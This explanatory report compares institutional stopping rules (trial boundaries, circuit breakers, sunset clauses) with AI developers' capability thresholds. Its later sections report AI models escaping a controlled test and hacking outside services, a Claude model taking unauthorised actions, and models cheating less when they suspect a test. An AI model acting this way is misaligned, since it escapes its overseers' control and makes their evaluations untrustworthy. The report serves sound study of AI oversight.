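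Credit ratings had this problem in two ways. Take a simple CDO that holds two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default, whose senior slice loses money only if both default. The chance of that is 1% if the defaults are independent, but 10% if the same fall in house prices would cause both. The agencies' models gave too little weight to such common causes. Most mortgage-based securities had ratings from two or three agencies, but a second rating offered little protection when it came from a model with the same weakness.

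Checkers who depend on the same customer can also share a blind spot. If the contractor pays all three inspectors, they have the same reason to overlook the same shallow foundations, even if they use different maps.

### Gradual disempowerment

Institutions as different as markets and elections could also share a weakness. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. If AI systems replace people in most of those roles, that reason disappears for all three at once.

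Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the explicit influence people have on these systems when they vote, strike or boycott a company from the implicit influence they have because the systems rely on their work and thought. A state that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate, even if it never holds an election. The researchers think this implicit influence may be more important, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

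They apply this to the three systems in turn:

- In the economy, most people can buy what they want because they can sell their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and pay for labour about 60%. If AI systems can do the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep human staff lose out to firms that don't, and less of the money reaches workers.
- States gain an incentive to represent their citizens by depending on their taxes and cooperation. A government that lives mainly on taxes from AI companies' profits has less of that incentive.
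- In culture, an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them. That limit becomes weaker if AI systems can keep an idea in circulation without human believers.

Each change makes the others harder to resist. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. This could happen without a sudden leap in what AI can do or an AI system that sets out to seize power.

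In the milder outcome, people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities. National income could rise in either case, so it would be a poor warning signal. Wages might be no better, since in a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues they grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

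The city on the tidal river shows how separate checks could weaken together. Suppose its port employs thousands of residents, who pay most of the city's taxes. If they think the walls are unsafe, they can strike, move away or vote against the mayor, and the council has reason to fear all three. Then the port replaces its workers with AI and becomes the city's main taxpayer. A strike no longer stops any ships, and the city loses little revenue when residents leave. Residents can still vote, but the port's owners now have the most money to spend on the campaign, and they may care more about protecting the quays than the houses.

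### Which premises have evidence?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a similar account, assume AI will keep improving without interruption. This assumption matters because people keep some bargaining power as long as essential work still needs them. If progress stopped halfway, their wages might even rise. But a pause of a few years would only delay the process Kulveit and colleagues describe. To refute their argument, a critic would need a reason to expect that AI will stop improving, or that people will stop it, before it can replace most human work.

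Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that people would notice what was happening and act together to prevent it. They reply that the losses would reinforce one another, and that AI could give states new power over what people believe. These are good reasons to expect resistance to be difficult, but they don't show that it would fail. While their votes and labour still count, voters could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds or the ownership.

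Pensioners show that people can keep their influence after they stop working. In rich democracies they vote in large numbers, own a good deal of property and receive generous public support. But workers pay for much of that support and expect to retire themselves, so their example doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone worked.

Some premises of the argument have more evidence than others. It is well documented that today's economies depend on human labour, although Kulveit and colleagues overstate how stable labour's share of income has been. In 2014 Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found that labour's share had fallen in most countries since the early 1980s, by about 5 percentage points of corporate output worldwide. This fall did not by itself make people powerless.

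The claim that states serve their citizens because they need them has mixed support. Oil-rich countries offer a partial test, since their governments need less tax from citizens. In 2001 Michael Ross found that countries with oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more autocratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. But Norwegians went on working, so Norway is only a limited guide to an economy that doesn't need people's work.

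History also shows that a state can depend on people without treating them well. Kulveit and colleagues cite the spread of public schooling as a sign that states invest in the citizens they rely on. But Agustina Paglayan, one of the scholars they cite for this, argued in 2022 that governments often expanded primary schools after internal conflicts to teach obedience. A state that needs its people's cooperation may get it by shaping what they want instead of serving them.

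The claim that AI will replace nearly all human work is a forecast. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it may also do the new tasks better than people can. Their concern is reasonable because AI can learn many kinds of work, but we can't tell from the history of earlier machines whether they're right.

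The premise that the checks would weaken together has the least evidence behind it, and the size of the danger depends heavily on it. If workers lost their bargaining power but elections stayed effective, people could vote to protect everyone's income. Researchers could begin to test the premise by comparing regions that have lost many jobs to automation with similar regions that have not, to see whether governments in the first group became less responsive to their residents.

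## How do institutions decide to stop without proof?

Many institutions decide when to stop by choosing a rule in advance and accepting that it will sometimes be wrong. Nobody can prove that a town's flood walls are good enough, but its council can agree today, for example, to close the riverside road if any wall leans by more than 4 centimetres. Bankruptcy law and fixed election dates also work this way. Clinical trials have some of the most carefully designed stopping rules, because stopping a trial too early or too late can lead to deaths.

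### Why repeated looks at the data mislead

A clinical trial randomly assigns patients to different treatments and compares the results. Researchers usually call a difference significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. That figure assumes they test once, at the end. But a trial may last for years, and researchers want to stop it early if one treatment is killing people.

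Each look at the data gives chance another opportunity to mislead. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the risk of a false positive when researchers keep testing two equally good treatments at the 5% level:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one "significant" difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

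Five separate experiments, each tested at the 5% level, would carry a 23% risk (1 − 0.95⁵) of at least one false positive. Analysing one trial five times carries a lower risk because each analysis includes all the earlier data. Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed their results early. He received answers about stopping rules for 38 of the trials, and 22 of those had none.

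Pocock's solution was to use a stricter level at every look. With five looks, a level of 1.58% each time keeps the overall risk at 5%. In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a rule that is very strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. It uses z, the difference between the treatments divided by its standard error. A single test at the 5% level requires a z of 1.96. With five equally spaced looks, O'Brien and Fleming's rule stops the trial at look k only if z is above

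2.04 × √(5/k).

| Look | z needed | Equivalent significance level | Pocock's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 0.0005% | 1.58% |
| 2 | 3.23 | 0.13% | 1.58% |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.84% | 1.58% |
| 4 | 2.28 | 2.3% | 1.58% |
| 5 | 2.04 | 4.1% | 1.58% |

In effect, the rule requires the same total lead at every look. Suppose a trial will give each of two drugs to 500 patients, about half of whom recover. The required lead is about 33 recoveries, both at the end and at the first look, when only 100 patients have finished each treatment. Chance hardly ever produces so large a lead that early.

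*Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the plan for a trial of when to start dialysis in intensive care, allowed for two early looks at the data under O'Brien and Fleming's stopping rule. These looks raised the number of patients needed only slightly, from 546 to 560.

Researchers must choose the stopping rule before they see the data, because otherwise they could pick the rule that gives the conclusion they want. In one of Pocock's examples, a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, tumours shrank in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. At the fifth and last look at the data, z was 2.06, which is not significant by Pocock's rule but would just have been significant by O'Brien and Fleming's.

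A fixed number of looks at the data also ensures that the trial ends. Abraham Wald's sequential test, which manufacturers used for quality control in the Second World War, has no maximum length. According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, this may be why it never became common in medicine.

### Who decides to stop a trial?

Large trials often have a data monitoring board, a small group of doctors and statisticians who review the results as they come in. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes how these boards should work. The sponsor, who is responsible for the trial, appoints the board, but its members should have no other important ties to the sponsor. They agree on a written charter, ideally before the first patient enrols. They compare the treatments in closed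 session, because doctors in the trial who knew which treatment was ahead might treat or recruit patients differently.

The board can recommend stopping a trial because the treatment works, because it does harm, or because the trial is unlikely to show anything. The board usually needs less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. The sponsor makes the final decision.

Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, describe a Brazilian trial of a procedure for removing clots from the arteries of stroke patients. The researchers stopped recruiting because the interim results showed a benefit when 174 of a planned 690 patients had completed follow-up. The benefit remained when they added the results of 47 more patients who had already joined.

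Stopping a trial early for benefit can exaggerate the benefit, because a trial is most likely to meet the threshold for stopping when chance makes the treatment look better than it is. In 2010 Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 others on the same questions. Given the average difference they found, a treatment that cut risk by 20% in the other trials would appear to cut it by 43% in those that stopped early. Critics replied that excluding trials stopped early for benefit from the comparison group makes treatments look weaker than they are, so the true exaggeration is probably smaller.

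### The Women's Health Initiative

In the 1990s many doctors believed that hormones could protect women from heart disease after menopause. The Women's Health Initiative tested this by giving 16,608 women either oestrogen with progestin or a placebo. *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how the test ended.

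To write the stopping rule, statisticians showed the board imaginary results and asked whether its members would stop the trial. The final plan set O'Brien-Fleming boundaries for 15 half-yearly reviews of the data. The board would consider stopping for harm only if one disease crossed its boundary and a "global index", which counted women who had suffered any of the main diseases or died of another cause, also pointed towards harm.

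In April 2002 the figures showed breast cancer in 160 of the 8,506 women on hormones and 116 of the 8,102 on the placebo. The test statistic for breast cancer was z = −3.19, past the boundary of −2.32, and the global index also pointed towards harm. The statisticians added two more months of data, and z was −2.92, still past the boundary. On 31 May the board recommended stopping, and the director of the government institute that sponsored the trial agreed. The trial ended about three years early.

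The result depended on the designers' assumption that hormones would affect cancer slowly, which led them to give less weight to cases in a woman's first ten years in the trial. Without those weights, z in April was −2.05, and breast cancer would not have crossed its boundary. The first published analysis left the weights out to make the results easier to understand, which led some readers to doubt that the increase in breast cancer was real.

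In a sister trial of oestrogen alone, the number of strokes was close to the boundary for stopping the trial by late 2003, but no disease had crossed its boundary, and the board could not agree on whether to continue. The institute set up another committee to review the results and stopped the trial in February 2004, using the stopping rules as guidance rather than as a binding test.

Later evidence supports the breast cancer finding. *European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition* reports that, over more than 20 years of follow-up, women who had received combined hormones had a 28% higher rate of breast cancer. Their deaths from breast cancer were 35% higher, but chance could explain that difference. In the trial of oestrogen alone, the rate of breast cancer was 22% lower and deaths from it were 40% lower, which the designers had not expected.

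But many people drew too broad a conclusion. *Progesterone from ovulatory menstrual cycles is an important cause of breast cancer* points out that the trial "nearly abolished" hormone treatment, though the women in it were 63 on average and started treatment about 12 years after menopause. Many women who want hormones for hot flushes are much younger. Swain (2026), in *Contemporary hormone therapy does not worsen cardiovascular risk*, reports a long-term study in which women aged 45 to 59 who took hormones had no higher risk of heart attack, stroke, blood clots or death.

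In November 2025 the FDA began removing its most prominent warnings from hormone products. Three patches whose labels changed in October 2026 still carry warnings about breast cancer and cardiovascular disease, but in a less prominent place, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026). The trial's stopping boundary had settled whether the women in it should keep taking those pills, not whether a woman of 50 should start.

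Anderson and colleagues published the boundaries and the figures, so outsiders can check the decision. That isn't always possible. *An Investigation of the Shortcomings of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* found that 24 of 68 trials with planned early looks at the data did not disclose their stopping rule.

### Halting a stock market

On 19 October 1987 American share prices fell by more than 20%, partly because falling prices frightened other investors into selling. The New York Stock Exchange responded with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after a steep fall. According to Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?*, the first trigger, set in 1988, was a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index, then about 12%. By October 1997 the exchange had raised the trigger to 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that this was less than 5%. The trigger halted trading on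 a day when the Dow lost only 7%, and in 1998 the exchange began setting triggers as percentages.

NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) sets out the current rule, which compares the S&P 500 share index with its previous close:

| Fall in the index | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
| 13% | Trading stops again for at least 15 minutes |
| 20% | Trading stops for the day |

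The first two levels apply only until 3:25 p.m., and each can halt trading only once a day.

On 16 March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the first trigger was 2,521.24 points, according to People's Pundit Daily's *Futures Indicate Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Could Halt Trading* (2020). The index fell below it almost as soon as trading opened, causing the third of four halts that month. The index kept falling after trading resumed and ended the day down 12%, just short of the second trigger.

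A halt is meant to give people time to check the news and find buyers, and prices may have good reason to fall, so the further fall doesn't show that the halt failed. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts in March had calmed the market. But the exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody can observe how the same days would have gone without a halt.

The main argument against circuit breakers is that they may push prices toward the trigger, because investors who fear being trapped by a halt hurry to sell as it gets closer. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. The market closed early that day, and again on 7 January after less than half an hour of trading. Regulators then suspended the rule. Because the two levels were so close together, this is better evidence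 against China's design than against circuit breakers in general.

### Making the drug company prove its case

A trial continues by default, but a new drug stays off the market unless its maker shows that it should be sold, so inconclusive evidence is enough to keep it off. American law has required makers to show that new drugs are safe since 1938, the year after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. Since 1962 they have also had to show that their drugs work.

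For decades the FDA usually expected two successful trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking effective in one trial, its chance of doing so in two is 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600. The second trial protects patients from useless drugs but delays good ones. Officials can expect public anger if they approve a harmful drug, but probably less if they delay a good one, because patients who die waiting for it may never hear of it.

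Once a drug is on sale, the advantage shifts from the regulator to the maker. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on condition that the maker ran another trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit. The maker contested the FDA's proposal to withdraw the drug, and Makena stayed on the market until 2023.

### Final courts and expiry dates

In *Brown v. Allen* (1953), Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the US Supreme Court that "we are infallible only because we are final". He thought that a higher court, if one existed, would overturn many of its decisions too. State court convictions were themselves less final than they seemed, because the ruling in the case let federal courts thoroughly re-examine them, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Brown v. Allen (1953)*.

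Fisher objects in *The Claim of Judicial Finality in the United States* that the Supreme Court has not had the last word in practice. For example, in 1970 the Court ruled that Congress could not lower the voting age to 18 for state elections, and a constitutional amendment lowered it the next year. Fisher is right about constitutional questions, which people can reopen for as long as they care about them. Jackson's remark fits individual cases better, because the losing side usually has nowhere else to appeal.

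Even an acknowledged mistake may not reopen a case. In 2008 the Supreme Court banned the death penalty for raping a child, partly because it believed no federal law allowed that punishment. The justices had overlooked a military law Congress had passed two years earlier. Louisiana asked for a rehearing, but the justices refused.

The gravest error a final court can make is letting the state execute an innocent person. Since 1973, American courts and officials have cleared about 200 people who had been on death row. Admirand and Cohen (2013) argue that the Supreme Court should reconsider capital punishment because the risk of such an error is always present.

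A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. As the ban neared its end, the criminologist Christopher Koper found in a study for the Justice Department that it was too early to judge the effect on gun violence, partly because people still owned millions of large magazines made before the ban. Congress let the ban expire without an answer on whether it had reduced gun violence.

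Legislators can also renew a law out of habit or fear. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The stock market's current circuit breakers also began as a temporary scheme. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021) records the exchange's request to make them permanent. The SEC approved the request in 2022, by which time the exchanges had four halts to study.

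### Why the easiest triggers to check can miss the point

The five kinds of rule differ in who can confirm that something has met them and in how easily people can undo the result:

| Rule | Who sets it | What it measures | Who can confirm it | Error it accepts | Can the decision be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trial boundary** | Sponsor, statisticians and board | Difference in patients' outcomes | The board, and outsiders if researchers publish the plan and data | Stopping because of chance | Rarely, but others can run a new trial |
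| **Drug approval** | Legislature and regulator | Results of the maker's trials | Mainly the regulator | Delaying good drugs and passing some bad ones | Yes, often slowly |
| **Circuit breaker** | Exchanges and regulator | Fall in a share index | Anyone | Interrupting a justified fall | Yes, within minutes or by the next trading day |
| **Final court** | Constitution and legislature | Whether the highest court has ruled | Anyone | Letting a wrong ruling stand | Sometimes, but never after an execution |
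| **Sunset clause** | Legislature | The date | Anyone | Ending a useful law | Yes, by passing it again |

The easier a trigger is to confirm, the less it tends to reflect what people care about. Anyone can check a date, but a date doesn't show whether a law works. A trial's stopping boundary is tied much more closely to patients' health, but in April 2002 only a few people could see that the hormone trial had crossed one. The outcomes people care about often take years to appear, and people disagree about how to weigh them, so a trigger that everyone can check today has to leave much of them out. AI developers who set capability thresholds face the same difficulty.

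Basing a decision to stop on what is easy to measure can be dangerous. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are easy to count on a recording. Researchers then tested whether the drugs helped patients live longer. They stopped testing two of the drugs in 1989, when 56 of 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo.

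Death is the clearest exception to the trade-off in medicine, because it is both important and easy to confirm. The dialysis trial used deaths as its trigger, which made sense in intensive care, where about half of its patients died within two months. The same trigger would have been nearly useless in the hormone trial. By early 2002, 2.52% of the women on hormones and 2.51% of those on the placebo had died, and Anderson and colleagues describe total deaths as "too insensitive" to the diseases they were studying.

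A trigger can also be both hard to check and badly aimed. The hormone trial's plan gave less weight to heart disease in the first three years, when the risk seemed to rise, so the board had to ask for unweighted figures as well. Institutions have good reason to abandon such triggers, so the rules that survive may make the trade-off between being easy to check and being well aimed look stricter than it is.

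An institution can reduce the trade-off by using a simple trigger to start a review, as the hormone trial did. If a wall leans by more than 4 centimetres, the city could close the riverside road at once and send inspectors who have never worked for the contractor. Residents could read the gauge themselves, and the inspectors would look for problems it can't measure. The road would stay shut until the inspectors had evidence that the wall was sound. If the gauge were faulty, the road would have been closed unnecessarily for a few days.

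## Have AI developers' capability thresholds worked as stop signals?

Under the city's rule, the riverside road closes if a wall leans by more than 4 centimetres. Since 2023 the leading AI companies have published promises of the same form, known as if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company will add stricter safeguards or hold the model back until they are in place. These capability thresholds have led companies to build safeguards and delay some work. But the company that makes the promise usually runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the promise.

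People can accept such a rule without agreeing on when dangerous abilities will arrive. Someone who expects them in twenty years loses little by promising to act if they appear next year. The company also chooses its response before it has a finished model it is eager to sell, much as researchers choose a trial's stopping rule before they see the data.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training if a model's abilities outpaced the safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

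Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. Its promise was therefore vaguest for the models most likely to require a pause.

The policy did change what Anthropic built. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company developed classifiers, which are programs that screen questions and answers for content that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and credits the policy with pushing it to develop them.

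Anthropic's log of revisions also shows how easily a company can change its own rules. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the next version of its policy allowed six months. The old policy had also required a safety margin, so that tests would detect dangerous capabilities well before a model fully developed them. Anthropic admitted that in one field it had relied on rough predictions, because its methods could not measure the margin with confidence. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, it expanded the list of insiders that the ASL-3 security standard did not have to protect against. Anthropic published all of these changes, and each was fairly small, but it could make them itself, whereas a drug company can't relax the FDA's requirements shortly before its product has to meet them.

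### Why the biology tests stopped giving clear answers

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, explaining that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models had clearly come close to some thresholds, but Anthropic often couldn't tell whether they had crossed them.

Biological weapons were its main example. Claude models now pass most of the tests that Anthropic can run quickly, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing does not show that the risk is high, because a model that can answer questions about a laboratory procedure may not be able to help someone carry it out.

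A test for dangerous models becomes less informative as more harmless models pass it. Suppose that one model in five is dangerous and that every dangerous model passes a test of biological knowledge. If only 10% of harmless models also pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 71%. If 90% of harmless models pass because models in general know more, a pass raises it only to 22%. Failing the test still shows that a model is harmless, but few models fail.

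Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

OpenAI has had the same difficulty. It rates a model's biological capability as High if the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of this for Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Astra exceeded the guideline score on three, but two of those tests may have become too easy to be informative.

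One of them, a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, had a guideline of 80%. Astra scored 63%, equivalent to 38 correct answers. It also declined to answer many questions fully, and counting those as correct raised its score to 90%. OpenAI uses the higher figure because a model that refuses may still know the answer. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means the scoring method determined whether Astra exceeded the guideline. OpenAI treated Astra as High and noted that laboratory studies might eventually change that conclusion.

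The wording of a threshold can be as unclear as the test. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerned AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling either the speed of progress or researchers' productivity. If progress is proportional to the square root of researchers' productivity times the square root of computing power, doubling productivity alone speeds up progress by only 41%. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the speed of progress.

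When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it usually added the safeguards anyway. That works when the safeguards are affordable, as the ASL-3 ones were. A long and costly pause is harder to justify on the same evidence, and persuading competitors to join it is harder still. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help convince other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty weakened the case.

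### Should one company stop if its rivals don't?

Anthropic gave two further reasons for the rewrite: governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules, and a single company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards. For example, the research institute RAND judged in a report that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

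The new policy also warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe", according to a passage quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. In April 2025, OpenAI had similarly reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

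Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, but it describes them as public goals rather than "hard commitments". It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and requires outside review in some circumstances.

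The argument about rivals has some force. If one of five equally advanced companies stops, the other four can still build the dangerous model, and the company that stopped may have been the most careful. But all five can reason this way, and then nobody stops. A promise to pause if the others do would avoid this problem, provided each company could confirm that the others had paused.

Critics see the change as a broken promise. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that a statement of 18 November, organised by the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to the article, the signatories, who include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers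 also cited the company's decision in February to drop unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #86* (2026) reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

The critics are right that a promise to stop matters most when the company has the most to lose by stopping. If it withdraws the promise as that point approaches, competitors and governments have less reason to rely on its next one. The banks Kornai described had the same problem when they threatened to stop lending to failing firms. Anthropic's defenders can answer that it was at least open about the change. It could have kept the old wording and defined ASL-4 so loosely that any model would comply. Anthropic says it rejected that option because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have kept the original promise, because it withdrew the promise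 before reaching the higher levels.

Version 3.3, the latest in Anthropic's log as of July 2026, took effect on 26 May and revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Since April the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks that summer after two incidents, in one of which a Claude model took unauthorised actions. Anthropic had by then dropped its promise to pause, and it acted because of the incidents rather than a test score.

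### How OpenAI handled Astra

OpenAI's thresholds faced their hardest case in August 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, has a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

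OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI acted on that suspicion without waiting for proof:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After a security incident in July | Paused some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter security rules |
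| 18 August | Announced the two-week pause and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | Classed Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

The two-week pause is poor evidence that the threshold worked. In July, OpenAI models escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services (Fortune, 2026). Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company paused training, including some of Astra's, after this incident to secure its research systems. Earlier in the week that OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra, its employees told a security conference that they were slowing research down, Axios reports.

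OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. It doesn't show how long the largest training run would have stayed on hold for either reason alone.

The threshold itself had clearer effects on how OpenAI worked. Once OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical, it extended monitoring to every use of the model with software tools, including uses outside training and testing. Staff now receive serious alerts and are expected to stop the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. Monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers. OpenAI also encrypted stored versions of Astra, paused work that didn't comply, and at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

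The decision to class Astra as Critical still required judgement. Astra earned a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have learned about those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from more recent ones. When OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system, it found unknown flaws in both and developed working attacks. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model, but saw no successful attack on a fully protected target. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have relied on that last finding. OpenAI gave more weight to its own experts' findings and applied the label.

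OpenAI had less outside evidence for its next decision, that the safeguards were good enough. Its leaders made that decision after a recommendation from the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. They relied on a report that OpenAI has published only in summary, because the full version could help attackers. This is a sensible reason for secrecy, but without the full report, outsiders can't confirm that the safeguards were good enough.

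The standard has also loosened since the framework began. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated the risk remaining after safeguards as Medium or lower. OpenAI now asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. On the day it first classed Astra as Critical, OpenAI announced that the model had passed this test, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly released.

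The threshold thus worked as a checkpoint, and OpenAI accepted real costs and delays to pass it. OpenAI released the model less than four weeks after the first warning. That may have been enough time, since it had been strengthening its safeguards for earlier models, but only the company had all the information needed to judge.

### Computing power as a legal threshold

Laws often use a simpler trigger, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this before training begins:

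operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the words and parts of words in the training data. For example, a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens requires about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Under the European Union's AI Act, such a model would count as posing a possible "systemic risk", but it would fall below the American thresholds:

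| Law | Operations | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | The developer must notify the European Commission and, unless it shows that the model poses no systemic risk, assess and reduce the risks |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | The developer must publish safety information, and large companies must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Large developers must publish a similar plan |

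These thresholds identify which developers have additional duties, but none forbids training a larger model. Those duties still depend on tests and judgement.

A regulator with access to a developer's records can confirm the number of operations far more easily than it can confirm that a model could help make a weapon. The number is also available early enough to act on. But it measures ability poorly, so using it as a trigger again trades accuracy for ease of checking.

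A fixed computing threshold will miss a growing number of capable models as long as training methods keep improving. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is well below the American thresholds and only just above the European one. The estimate is uncertain and does not measure dangerous abilities directly.

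Training compute also leaves out what happens after training. When Astra found flaws in the browser, it worked for many hours and could split the task among up to 64 copies of itself. Someone using the same model with less time and computing power could achieve much less.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should therefore use training compute only as a first filter, to decide which models need closer examination. But that examination would depend on tests of the model, which are also becoming harder to interpret.

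### When models suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, examined this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one test, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. In the accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

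The 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, and it may have behaved the same way regardless. A model that suspected a test just as often in ordinary use might also behave consistently. The risk is greatest if the model can tell tests from ordinary use and follows the rules only in tests.

Anthropic has measured whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of testing to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Readers need that information to correct the results for the model's awareness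 of testing.

A small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line in the instructions stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but with stronger safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

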